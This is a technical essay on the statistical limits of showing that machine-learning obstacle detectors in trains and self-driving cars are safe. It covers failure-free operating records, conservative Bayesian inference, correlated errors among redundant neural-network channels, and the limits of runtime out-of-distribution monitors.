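Everyday operation produces images that no experimenter thought of. A train that has run for a year has been exposed to the light, weather and litter on its line, in the proportions in which they occur there. Safety engineers have long used operating records as evidence. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) mention in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the standards IEC 61508 and EN 50129 (for railway signalling) include "proven in use" arguments.

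Many hours of failure-free operation may provide little evidence about how often a detector misses obstacles. If a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, then 10,000 hours contain about ten encounters, and detecting all ten obstacles rules out only miss rates above 26%. Some misses also go unrecorded, because if the detector overlooks a person who then steps off the track in time, the log looks the same as it would for an empty line.

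### Even odds of doing it again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what a failure-free period implies about the future. Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for t₀ hours without a failure is e^(−λt₀). An observer who initially regards all values of λ as equally plausible, and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, should weight each value by that chance. Averaging the probability of surviving another t hours with these weights gives

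t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system therefore has a 50% chance of completing another 1,000 and a 9% chance of completing another 10,000. An observer would need to watch it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure before it had a 50% chance of completing another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that this observer is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about how a system was built. They therefore also consider an observer with definite beliefs, who wants even odds that the system will last a million hours but can test it for only 1,000 hours. They find starting beliefs that lead to this conclusion, but in two examples the observer must already hold nearly all of the final confidence before the test. The test raises the observer's estimate of the chance that the system will last a million hours from 45.8% to 50% in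 one example, and from 49.9% to 50% in the other.

A good development process could justify some of that initial confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini find that its track record is usually too short. If all n earlier products of a process met their requirement, and we knew nothing else about the process, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or about 92% after ten successes. Combining such a track record with a long failure-free test supports a stronger claim than either does alone, but not a much stronger one.

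In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the lowest failure probability anyone can justify claiming depends on the system and the available evidence. They deny that the 1993 paper set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000 per demand, although other authors often cite it for one. The limit has changed since 1993 because cheaper computers allow much longer simulated tests. Doubts about whether the test equipment judges the answers correctly matter more in such long tests.

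### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. By the 3/p rule, a fleet has to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

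Showing an improvement takes much more driving if the improvement is modest. If a fleet's true fatality rate is 20% below the human rate, it takes about 5 billion miles, with about 43 expected deaths. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles, according to a statement by Paddock quoted in Fortune (2016).

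Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, and the total has risen since. Even with no deaths, that distance would rule out only death rates above 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the rate for human drivers. It's also not obvious which deaths to count. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and one person died. The national figure includes such deaths, but better perception in the Waymo car could not have prevented this one.

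The record is better evidence about more common events. Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, and such crashes are frequent enough for a statistical comparison. However, this result is for whole vehicles with several kinds of sensor, not for an image classifier, which can misclassify objects in thousands of frames without causing a crash.

Kalra and Paddock base their calculation only on mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to the System Safety mailing list, objects that any developer would take many precautions, which justify some confidence before the vehicle drives its first mile. Its author and colleagues have worked out how much a driving record can add to that confidence, but they still find strong claims hard to prove.

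### Belief that a system never fails

Conventional software can, in principle, contain no faults, in which case its failure probability is zero. The probability of perfection is an assessor's degree of belief that the software has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue in their retrospective that the practices recommended by standards, which aim to avoid, remove or rule out faults, are evidence for this belief. They do not directly support a claim such as "fewer than one failure in a million demands". *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes experiments to test a theory of certification based on this idea. In this theory, following a standard creates confidence that the software has no faults, and that confidence supports a cautious prediction of failure-free operation.

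To make such a prediction, an assessor also needs beliefs about how often the system fails if it isn't perfect. Few assessors could justify a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only beliefs the assessor can justify. It then finds the worst conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the data.

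Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) applied it to the probability of perfection in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the system is perfect, and puts the rest of the belief on a single failure probability q. After n demands without a failure, the chance of surviving t more is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+t)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n]

The denominator is the probability of no failures in the first n demands. A perfect system was certain to produce this record, and an imperfect one would produce it with probability (1 − q)^n. The numerator is the probability of no failures in all n + t demands.

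The assessor has no opinion about q, so we use the value that gives the lowest chance of surviving future demands. Suppose θ = 0.5 and the system has handled 1,000 demands without failure, with another 1,000 to come. If q were 0.5, an imperfect system would almost certainly have failed already, so this one is almost certainly perfect. If q were one in a billion, the system would almost certainly survive the next 1,000 demands even if it were imperfect. The worst value is in between, at about one failure in 1,100 demands, and gives a 0.83 chance of surviving the next 1,000.

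When t equals n, there is a simple formula for the minimum. Write u for (1 − q)^n, so that the chance becomes [θ + (1 − θ)u²] / [θ + (1 − θ)u]. Setting its derivative to zero gives u = √θ/(1 + √θ), and the chance at that point is 2u, or

2√θ / (1 + √θ)

The table gives the minimum for this and other lengths of future operation. For comparison, the first row covers Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who has no prior knowledge.

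| Belief in perfection before operation | Next period a tenth as long | Equally long | Ten times as long | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior knowledge | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0 |
| θ = 0.1 | at least 0.90 | at least 0.48 | at least 0.16 | at least 0.10 |
| θ = 0.5 | at least 0.97 | at least 0.83 | at least 0.60 | at least 0.50 |
| θ = 0.9 | at least 0.996 | at least 0.97 | at least 0.93 | at least 0.90 |

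In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) confirm these numbers with a more general result. They treat each complete set of beliefs that fits the assessor's partial one as a separate inference problem, and search for the worst answer among them. Their solution includes Strigini and Povyakalo's case as a special case. In that solution, the worst chance equals (1 − q)^t × (n + t)/n, which is again 2u when t equals n. They also prove that spreading the remaining belief over many values of q cannot produce a worse result than putting it all on the worst single value.

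If an assessor's belief in perfection is 0.1, the guaranteed chance of an equally long period without failure is slightly lower than the observer without prior knowledge predicts, because that observer's beliefs about λ are not the worst possible. Over an unlimited future, the guaranteed chance is θ, the assessor's initial belief in perfection, and the record does not raise it.

### Why learned software gets no such guarantee

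If θ is zero, the formula reduces to (1 − q)^t. The result no longer depends on the record of n demands, and a large enough q brings the chance of t further successes as close to zero as we like. This is because successes cannot change the belief of an assessor who is certain of one value of q. If that value is 0.5, the assessor must put even 1,000 successes in a row down to luck. Such certainty would be unreasonable, but an assessor who states nothing about q has not ruled it out. With θ above zero, the assessor also gives perfection some probability, and each success shifts some belief towards it.

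Researchers in this tradition do not think θ can be above zero for learned driving software. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) assume that a classifier's failure probability is at least some small positive number. They cite comparisons of pedestrian detectors in which even the best kept making errors, and the Bayes error, which no classifier can avoid. A trained network also only approximates an unknown function, using finite data from limited sensors. Zhao and colleagues add that nobody can prove the design of such a network correct, and that a burst tyre can cause a fatal crash in any case.

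Errors by other detectors do not prove that a new one will make any, and Salako and Muhammad present their lower limit as a judgement that an assessor may reject. But an assessor would find it hard to justify believing that an image classifier is perfect. A short conventional program can be checked against its specification, but an image classifier has no specification. The track record of a training process doesn't help either, since nobody knows whether any earlier classifier was perfect.

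### Settling for nearly perfect

An assessor may believe that a classifier's failure probability is below some small bound ε without believing that it is zero. In the worst case, all of the belief θ then sits at ε, and the guaranteed chance is the one in the table multiplied by (1 − ε)^t. Suppose θ is 0.9 and ε is one in a million. If n and t are both 10,000 demands, the guaranteed chance falls only from 0.97 to 0.96. If both are a million, it falls to 0.36, and over an unlimited future it falls to zero. Near perfection therefore gives almost the same guarantee as perfection as long as the number of future demands is much smaller than 1/ε.

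Zhao and colleagues used a belief of this kind to revisit Kalra and Paddock's problem. Their assessor believes with probability θ that a car's fatality rate per mile is at most ε, which they set a hundred times below the human rate. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than the human rate p is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Reaching 95% confidence takes 69 million miles if θ is 90%, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, and 476 million if θ is 10%. The same formula gives 273 million miles for a θ of 50% and zero for a θ of 95%, because the assessor then starts with the required confidence.

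The lower mileage is therefore only as well justified as the initial belief, and being 90% sure that a new car is a hundred times safer than human drivers requires very good reasons. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing part of the belief on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They admit that the problem of justifying strong enough beliefs is still unsolved. Their method also can't support a claim that the rate is lower than ε, no matter how far the car drives.

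### When the record contains a failure

Self-driving cars have failed on inputs their developers did not foresee. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path.

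In another case described by Waymo, one of its driverless cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck in December 2023. The pickup was facing backwards behind a tow truck, angled across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move, so the failure was more one of prediction than of recognition. The fleet had by then driven more than 7 million miles without a human driver. The second collision shows why miles driven by identical cars are not independent tests, since they are likely to mishandle the same objects.

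A single failure proves that the system is not perfect. In Strigini and Povyakalo's setting, the guaranteed chance of surviving future demands then falls to zero, however long the operating record, a result that Salako and Muhammad defend in their 2025 paper. An assessor who stated only a belief in perfection has no stated belief left after a failure, so nothing rules out a very high failure probability. To avoid this, the assessor must also state beliefs about systems that are very reliable but imperfect.

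Salako and Muhammad work out how much evidence is then necessary. In their example, an assessor wants a 99% chance that a system will handle its next 46 demands. One calculation uses a complete set of beliefs, in which all failure probabilities are equally plausible. The conservative calculation uses only how much of that belief falls below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000.

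| Failures seen | Demands needed, complete beliefs | Demands needed, conservative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |

If the boundary at one in 10,000 were higher than about 2.2 in 10,000, no number of successes would be enough after a failure.

The table can also be used to compare two ways of counting demands after a repair. Littlewood advised starting again from zero, as described in the section on test sets. Salako and Muhammad cite later work by Littlewood and David Wright, which found it more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and to assume that the repair changed nothing. If the system fails on demand 1,000, then with complete beliefs it needs another 4,602 demands if the count restarts and another 8,229 if the record is kept.

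For road deaths, the corresponding numbers are in the billions of miles. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that has driven many miles without a death, then has one, and attributes it to bad luck. To support its earlier claim again, the company needs to drive further miles, and the number needed approaches 9.2 billion as the earlier record grows. With 43 deaths, supporting a death rate 20% below that of human drivers takes 79 billion miles by Zhao and colleagues' method and about 5 billion by Kalra and Paddock's.

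### Missed obstacles and false alarms in the log

Logs often record that a classifier failed but not how. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper examines how this missing detail affects a safety claim. Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that allows or stops planned movements. It can fail by stopping a safe movement (a false positive) or by allowing an unsafe one (a false negative).

The missing detail makes no difference until the monitor fails, but it makes a large difference after one failure. If the log records only "one failure", an assessor who was 90% confident in the monitor can regain 95% confidence after a finite number of further successes. Suppose instead that the log records the failure as a false negative. The assessor has said that a good monitor must fail sometimes, but not in which way, so a good monitor might produce only false positives. In that case, the false negative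 proves that this monitor is not a good one, and no number of further successes can restore the assessor's confidence.

The assessor can avoid this by also stating a minimum probability for each kind of failure. The number of successes needed is then finite but can still be very large. In one of the paper's examples, it is about 10 trillion, a thousand times more than when failure types are left out. Leaving them out can make the result far too optimistic, even though it may look cautious. If the types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest.

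Even with detailed logs, somebody has to decide which answers were wrong. If the monitor stops the car, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it, for instance in a simulator. Railways have the same problem when a train brakes for a dark shape that disappears before anyone looks.

Conservative inference also usually assumes that failures are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that when an assessor doubts this assumption, more failure-free operation can eventually lower the assessor's confidence. For example, a detector that misses one obstacle in a million, independently each time, has only a 37% chance of completing a million encounters without a miss, whereas a detector that fails only in snow is certain to complete any number of summer encounters without one. A very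 long failure-free run can therefore be better evidence that a detector fails only in snow than that it fails rarely and independently.

### New software and new places

All these calculations apply to one version of a system in one environment. Salako and Muhammad say that their 2026 results hold only between significant software updates or changes of environment, unless the assessor uses a more general model. Fleet operators update their software often. If a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and gets new software every two months, each version has a record of at most 20 million miles, which can exclude only fatality rates above 15 per 100 million miles, about fourteen times the human rate. Waymo has driven 127 million miles, but to satisfy Zhao and colleagues' confident assessor, a single version would need to have driven 69 million of them without a death.

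Adding up the miles of all versions assumes that no update made the software worse. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can increase the failure rate. Past improvement does not remove this risk. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 disengagements (occasions on which a human driver took over) from 51 months of Waymo's road tests. Using statistical models that extrapolate from earlier failures, they estimated a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car is safe. If the latest update had made the software much worse, the forecast would not change until the next failure.

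Some of the old version's record remains usable if there is independent evidence about the update. Suppose the old version has at least a 97% chance of running without failure for the next period, and an assessor is 90% sure that the new version fails only where the old one would have. The new version then has at least an 87% chance of running without failure, because its chance of failing is at most 3% plus 10%. For conventional software, a small and well-understood change might justify the 90%. Retraining a neural network could hardly justify it, since D'Amour and colleagues found that even a different random seed changes many of the answers.

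Operators can also limit how far ahead they need to predict. Bishop and colleagues proposed in 2022 that a fleet should start small and expand as failure-free operation accumulates, so that each decision depends only on a short future period. In the table of survival chances, an assessor with a θ of 0.5 can guarantee a survival chance of 0.97 for a period a tenth as long as the record, but only 0.60 for one ten times as long. If the classifier is imperfect, the assessor would instead need a belief that it is nearly perfect, and each update would still require a new argument.

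A failure-free record can be weaker evidence in a new location, even if the software stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. Suppose an obstacle detector has handled 100,000 encounters without a miss on a line where it never snows. The railway then installs it on a mountain line, where 10% of encounters happen in snow. The detector could miss every obstacle in snow, which would be a miss rate of 10% on the new line, and the old record contains no evidence against this.

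## Redundant channels and runtime monitors

If nobody can show that a classifier is right on every image, engineers can design the rest of the system to tolerate its errors. They can add channels that look for obstacles separately, so that the train fails to brake only if every channel misses the obstacle. They can also add a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the current image resembles those the classifier can handle, and stops the train if it doesn't. Both designs can use imperfect components, but engineers need evidence about how often those components fail together.

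### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues build their obstacle detector from modules with two channels, each with its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One channel interprets images with a trained network and the other with conventional image processing, although two differently trained networks would also be possible. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If the channels give different distances, the voter uses the shorter one, and if the disagreement lasts for long, it also signals a fault.

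In the paper's example, each channel misses 4% of obstacles. Published failure rates suggested that neither kind of image processing could get below 2% at the time. A module misses an obstacle only if both of its channels do. If the channels fail independently, the probability of this is

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

Gleirscher and colleagues also modelled faults in the cameras and the voter, and found that these hardly matter.

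They assume that the train meets an obstacle, or conditions such as dense fog that degrade the images, twice a day on average. Each such event is a demand. A single module would then produce 2/24 × 0.0016, or about 1.3 × 10^-4, dangerous misses per hour, which is one every ten months. (The paper prints 6 × 10^-5, which does not follow from its own inputs. A later remark that each module stays below 2 × 10^-4 fits the correct figure, and the final result does not depend on the wrong one.)

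The tolerable hazard rate is 10^-7 per hour, so one module is more than a thousand times too unreliable. The complete detector therefore has three modules, and the train brakes unless all three report a clear track. If the modules also fail independently, the rate of dangerous misses per hour is

2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10^-10

This is almost 300 times better than required. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that cameras alone can be enough for freight trains at up to 120 km/h. Peleska and colleagues repeat the claim in their longer report, but conclude that a convincing safety case for driverless high-speed passenger trains is not feasible today.

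By the same calculation, six much worse channels, each independently missing one obstacle in ten, would produce 8.3 × 10^-8 dangerous misses per hour, which is still tolerable. Almost all of the safety in this design comes from multiplying the miss rates, which is valid only if the channels fail independently.

### Obstacles that defeat every channel

Engineers call a single cause that disables several channels at once a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which deals with protection systems at particle accelerators, points out that even a small probability of such a failure can dominate the total. If c is the probability that a common cause defeats all channels on a given demand, and q is the probability that they all fail independently otherwise, the total is

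c + (1 − c) × q

For the freight train, q is 0.0016³, or about 4 in a billion. With two demands a day, c can be at most about 1.2 in a million if the train is to meet the tolerable hazard rate. Suppose one demand in 1,000 is a person in dark clothing at dusk whom none of the six channels can detect. The train would have 8.3 × 10^-5 dangerous misses per hour, more than 800 times the tolerable rate. Adding more channels of the same kind would not prevent these misses.

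By the 3/p rule, showing that c is below 1.2 in a million at 95% confidence takes about 2.5 million independent demands without a joint miss. At two demands a day, one train would need 3,400 years to meet that many. Testing the complete detector as a black box would take just as long, so the redundant design saves no testing unless engineers can justify independence another way. If they could assume independence, 118 obstacle images per channel without a miss would show, at 95% confidence, that all six miss rates are below 4%.

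Separate development does not make failures independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that independence cannot be assumed as a matter of principle even when separate teams write each version of a program. The reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 90% of obstacles are easy, and each channel misses 1% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each channel misses 31% of those. Each channel then misses 4% overall, as in the paper. Suppose also that for any particular obstacle the six channels fail independently. The probability that all six miss a randomly chosen obstacle is

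0.9 × 0.01⁶ + 0.1 × 0.31⁶ ≈ 0.000089

This is about 74 times the limit and more than 20,000 times the figure for independent channels. If five channels have already missed an obstacle, it is almost certainly a hard one, so the sixth has a 31% chance of missing it instead of 4%.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, an earlier version of their paper on million-year tests, Butler and Finelli (1991) made a related objection to redundant software. They accept that hardware parts with separate housings and power supplies may fail independently, because their failures follow physical laws. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and two programmers can make the same mistake even if they work separately. In one example, three versions of a program run once a second, and each fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently,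 the chance that at least two fail on the same input during an hour is about one in 100 million. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

Testing can't establish that versions fail independently when failures are this rare. Suppose each version has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in an hour. If they fail independently, any two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate is once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still most likely show no joint failure, and engineers would think the system much more reliable than it is. Experiments can refute independence, though. The best-known one, by Knight and Leveson, ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

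Redundancy can still help. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* also cites work by Hatton, who found that several versions can give useful gains even when their failures are not independent. But those gains don't justify multiplying six miss rates together, because that calculation assumes independent failures.

### Comparing the pixels that each channel relied on

Gleirscher and colleagues' result depends on independence, so they propose a test for it. The test uses an algorithm by Youcheng Sun and colleagues that finds the pixels essential to a classifier's answer. Both channels process the same obstacle images in the same order. For each image and channel, testers record a grid with non-zero values at the essential pixels. They then use a chi-squared test to check whether the two series of grids are independent. This standard method compares how often combinations occur with how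 often they would occur by chance. If the series are dependent, developers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that channels which pass this test also miss obstacles independently, but they report no results from applying it.

The conclusion does not follow, because the positions of the essential pixels do not determine whether a channel misses an obstacle. Independence of the positions therefore does not establish whether the misses are independent. Suppose one channel always relies on the upper half of the image and the other always on the lower half. Neither choice varies, so the two are statistically independent and the pair passes. If both channels miss every person at night, their misses still coincide completely.

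Good channels may also fail the test. If people stand sometimes on the left of the track and sometimes on the right, two channels that detect every person will both rely on the left of the image when someone is standing there, so their grids will be strongly dependent.

Testers could compare the misses directly, but a chi-squared test that finds no dependence only shows that any dependence was too weak to detect with the available images. Among 10,000 obstacle images, a common cause at the limit of 1.2 in a million would produce 0.012 joint misses on average. The proposed test may still help find two channels that rely on the same irrelevant part of the picture, such as a level crossing in the background.

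Gleirscher and colleagues treat bad weather separately as the one common cause they cannot avoid. A camera can detect dense fog because successive images are identical and show no shapes, and it can detect heavy snow because the image looks like random noise. They expect at least one channel to detect these conditions, after which the train makes an emergency stop. A thinner mist that leaves the rails visible but hides a distant person would not trigger either check. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes another common problem, in which wrong calibration shifts the measured positions of objects while each sensor still appears to work normally. On a railway, such a fault could make an obstacle on the track appear to be beside it.

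### How often networks make the same mistakes

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how far the errors of neural networks coincide. They use the correlation ρ, which is 0 if two networks err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same images. If each network has an error rate of p, both are wrong with probability

ρ × p × (1 − p) + p²

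If two networks each have an error rate of 4%, a correlation of 0.6 between their errors raises the probability that both are wrong from 0.16% to about 2.5%, so the second network prevents fewer than half of the first network's errors. When error rates are very small, the probability that both are wrong is roughly the correlation multiplied by the error rate of one network. A correlation of 0.01 then means that adding the second network reduces the error rate by a factor of only about 100, however reliable the two networks are.

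The Wuppertal researchers trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and CIFAR-10 images. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for CIFAR-10. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Training the two networks on separate images lowered the correlation to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for CIFAR-10.

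They also penalised the networks during training for making the same mistakes. A strong penalty brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from more than 91% to about 72%. Less overlap between mistakes is not much of an improvement if the networks make more of them. A mild penalty raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

In another experiment, five networks each read three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a simple imitation of different sensors. The average correlation fell to 0.24. The networks had error rates between 18% and 30%, so if their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about 0.1% of digits. They were all wrong on about 3%. When five networks read the same image of a letter, all five were wrong on about 4% of letters, compared with less than 0.001% if their errors had been independent.

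To work out what such correlations would mean for six channels, we need a model of how misses depend on one another. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) mentions the beta-binomial model for dependent sensor errors. In this model, each obstacle has its own probability of escaping a channel, the same for every channel, and these probabilities vary between obstacles according to a beta distribution. It is a smoother version of the easy and hard obstacles above. For the five letter-reading networks, whose average correlation was 0.67, the model predicts that all five are wrong on 4.1% of images, which is close to the measured value. With six channels that each miss 4% of obstacles, it gives:

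| Correlation between two channels' misses | Probability that all six miss | Dangerous misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.1 × 10^-9 | 3.4 × 10^-10 |
| 0.01 | 5.3 × 10^-8 | 4.4 × 10^-9 |
| 0.035 | 1.3 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-7 |
| 0.24 (digits from different angles) | 8.2 × 10^-4 | 6.8 × 10^-5 |
| 0.58 (letters, separate training images) | 1.1 × 10^-2 | 9.0 × 10^-4 |

A correlation of 0.035 is enough to raise the hazard rate to the tolerable limit. At 0.24, the six channels still miss only about one-fiftieth as many obstacles as one channel, but the hazard rate is nearly 700 times the limit. The correlations come from toy images and small networks, so they may not hold for a railway, where one channel in each module also uses conventional image processing, and would have to be measured there.

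Measuring the correlation between the channels' errors takes many test images. With N images, the estimate of a correlation close to zero has a standard error of about 1/√N. If two channels each have an error rate of p, the product rule is roughly right only when the correlation is no larger than about p, and showing this takes about 4/p² images. Testing directly that both channels rarely fail together takes 3/p². Gottschalk and colleagues therefore conclude that proving low correlation needs about as much data as the direct test it should replace.

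### Different sensors and different architectures

Recent studies find shared errors in larger systems too. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, compared a detector that uses only cameras with one that uses only LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. On 187,544 objects from road scenes, the camera detector missed 53.6% and the LiDAR detector 39.8%. If the misses were independent, both would have missed 21.3% of the objects. In fact, both missed 31.2%. The same excess appears at every distance:

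| Distance | Missed by camera | Missed by LiDAR | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

The objects include many that were far away or partly hidden, so these are not the miss rates of a safety system. The comparison is still informative because the two sensors use different physical principles and might seem the best candidates for independence. They complement each other to some extent. The camera detector alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, so it is most useful for small objects that reflect few laser pulses.

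Networks that process the same images can share errors because the images lack information. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained networks with five different architectures to diagnose skin lesions. All of them misclassified the same 823 images, although chance would have produced between zero and three such cases. Six experienced dermatologists examined 190 of these difficult images and 80 that all the networks had classified correctly. Their diagnoses were right for 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the others. Some of the difficult images were blurred, but Cino and colleagues could not fully explain the shared errors.

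People and networks also share errors on distorted photographs. With artificial distortions, Li and colleagues measured an agreement between their errors of 0.15 to 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images. A human observer is therefore a more diverse second channel than another network of the same type, though not an independent one.

*Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) tested ten architectures on images that record many wavelengths of light at each pixel. Of the pixels that at least one network misclassified, 30% were misclassified by seven or more. All ten misclassified 1,779 pixels, nearly all from two classes. The four most accurate networks shared more of their errors than the ten did on average, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same tendency among language models. A plausible reason is that better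 training removes the avoidable mistakes, which differ between networks, and leaves the hard cases. If so, improving each channel can make the independence assumption less accurate even as it improves the whole system.

Another design avoids the assumption by giving the channels different roles. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) backs up a machine-learning component with a safety layer that engineers can verify. The guarantee assumes that this layer never fails within its verified domain. This again assumes perfection, but of a component chosen because engineers can check it. The railway would still have to show that the obstacles it meets lie within that domain.

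### Errors that a monitor lets through

A runtime monitor does not need to find the obstacle. It only needs to recognise that the classifier's answer may be wrong. The monitor that Cheng and colleagues attached to the Audi steering network, for example, gives a warning when a neuron's value leaves the range recorded in training. If the system responds safely to every warning, the remaining risk is

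error rate × share of errors without a warning

If a classifier is wrong on 2% of images and the monitor misses 5% of those errors, 0.1% of images lead to an error without a warning.

This twentyfold improvement is not enough for the freight train. To bring a single channel with a 4% miss rate down to 1.2 misses per million demands, the monitor could let through only 3 in 100,000 of the channel's misses. Showing that at 95% confidence takes about 100,000 missed obstacles, with the monitor giving a warning for every one. A channel that misses 4% of obstacles produces that many misses in 2.5 million demands, the same number of demands as before. A monitor is in effect another redundant channel, and the dangerous event is again two components failing together.

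The share of errors missed is also hard to find in the literature on monitors, because most monitors try to detect unfamiliar inputs instead of errors. This is called out-of-distribution detection. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes unfamiliar inputs as those that belong to none of the categories in the training set. A monitor for an animal classifier might therefore reject a picture of a car. This definition is less useful for an obstacle detector, because a fallen tree belongs to the category "obstacle" even if the training images contain no trees.

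An unfamiliar image need not lead to an error, and a familiar one can. Here is an invented example with 10,000 images and an error rate of 2%:

| | Classified correctly | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9,580 | 120 |
| Unfamiliar | 220 | 80 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag all 300 images in the bottom row and no others. It would catch only 80 of the 200 errors, leaving an error rate of 1.2%, and would also flag 220 images that the classifier handles correctly. A published detection rate of 95% for unfamiliar images therefore cannot be used as the 95% in the calculation above.

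*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) finds the opposite confusion in many existing methods. Some methods treat an image as unfamiliar if the classifier is uncertain about it. But a classifier can be uncertain about a familiar image, such as the dark shape at dusk that is a person in 30% of cases, and confident about an object it has never been trained on. Other methods measure how far the network's internal values for an image are from those for the training images. They fail if the network gives an unfamiliar object much the same values as a familiar one. Larger networks, more data and training on examples of unfamiliar images do not remove the mismatch between what these methods measure and whether an image is unfamiliar.

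On a railway, a warning about the dark shape would be useful even though the image is familiar, so a method can be poor at detecting unfamiliar images and still help detect errors. Confident misses are a more important failure. If a network ignores a grey tarpaulin, a monitor that reads only the network's last layers will probably accept the image, for the same reason that a characterizer connected to those layers would miss the tarpaulin. A monitor with its own camera or other sensor does not depend on those layers, though it may still miss the tarpaulin for other reasons.

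### Limits on learning what is unfamiliar

Developers can usually train a monitor only on images they already have, which are familiar by definition. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that under some conditions no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, however many familiar examples it receives. One requirement for learning to do so is, roughly, that a single rule can be the best possible both for classifying familiar inputs and for rejecting unfamiliar ones.

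This condition fails if the two kinds of input overlap. Suppose 1% of familiar images look exactly like 1% of unfamiliar ones, for instance because thick mist hides everything that would distinguish them. A rule can avoid errors on familiar images by accepting and correctly labelling every image, or avoid errors on unfamiliar images by rejecting every image. No rule can avoid both kinds of error, because it must either accept or reject both images when they look the same. If half of all inputs are familiar, even the best rule is wrong on at least 0.5% of all inputs.

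There is a second difficulty even without overlap. A monitor trained on familiar images must also accept images similar to them, or it would reject every new photograph. The training data do not show which unfamiliar objects on a particular railway will look similar enough to be accepted. Under the theorems, a monitor could still succeed if developers can restrict the possible unfamiliar inputs, but that restriction is an assumption about the world that the monitor cannot check.

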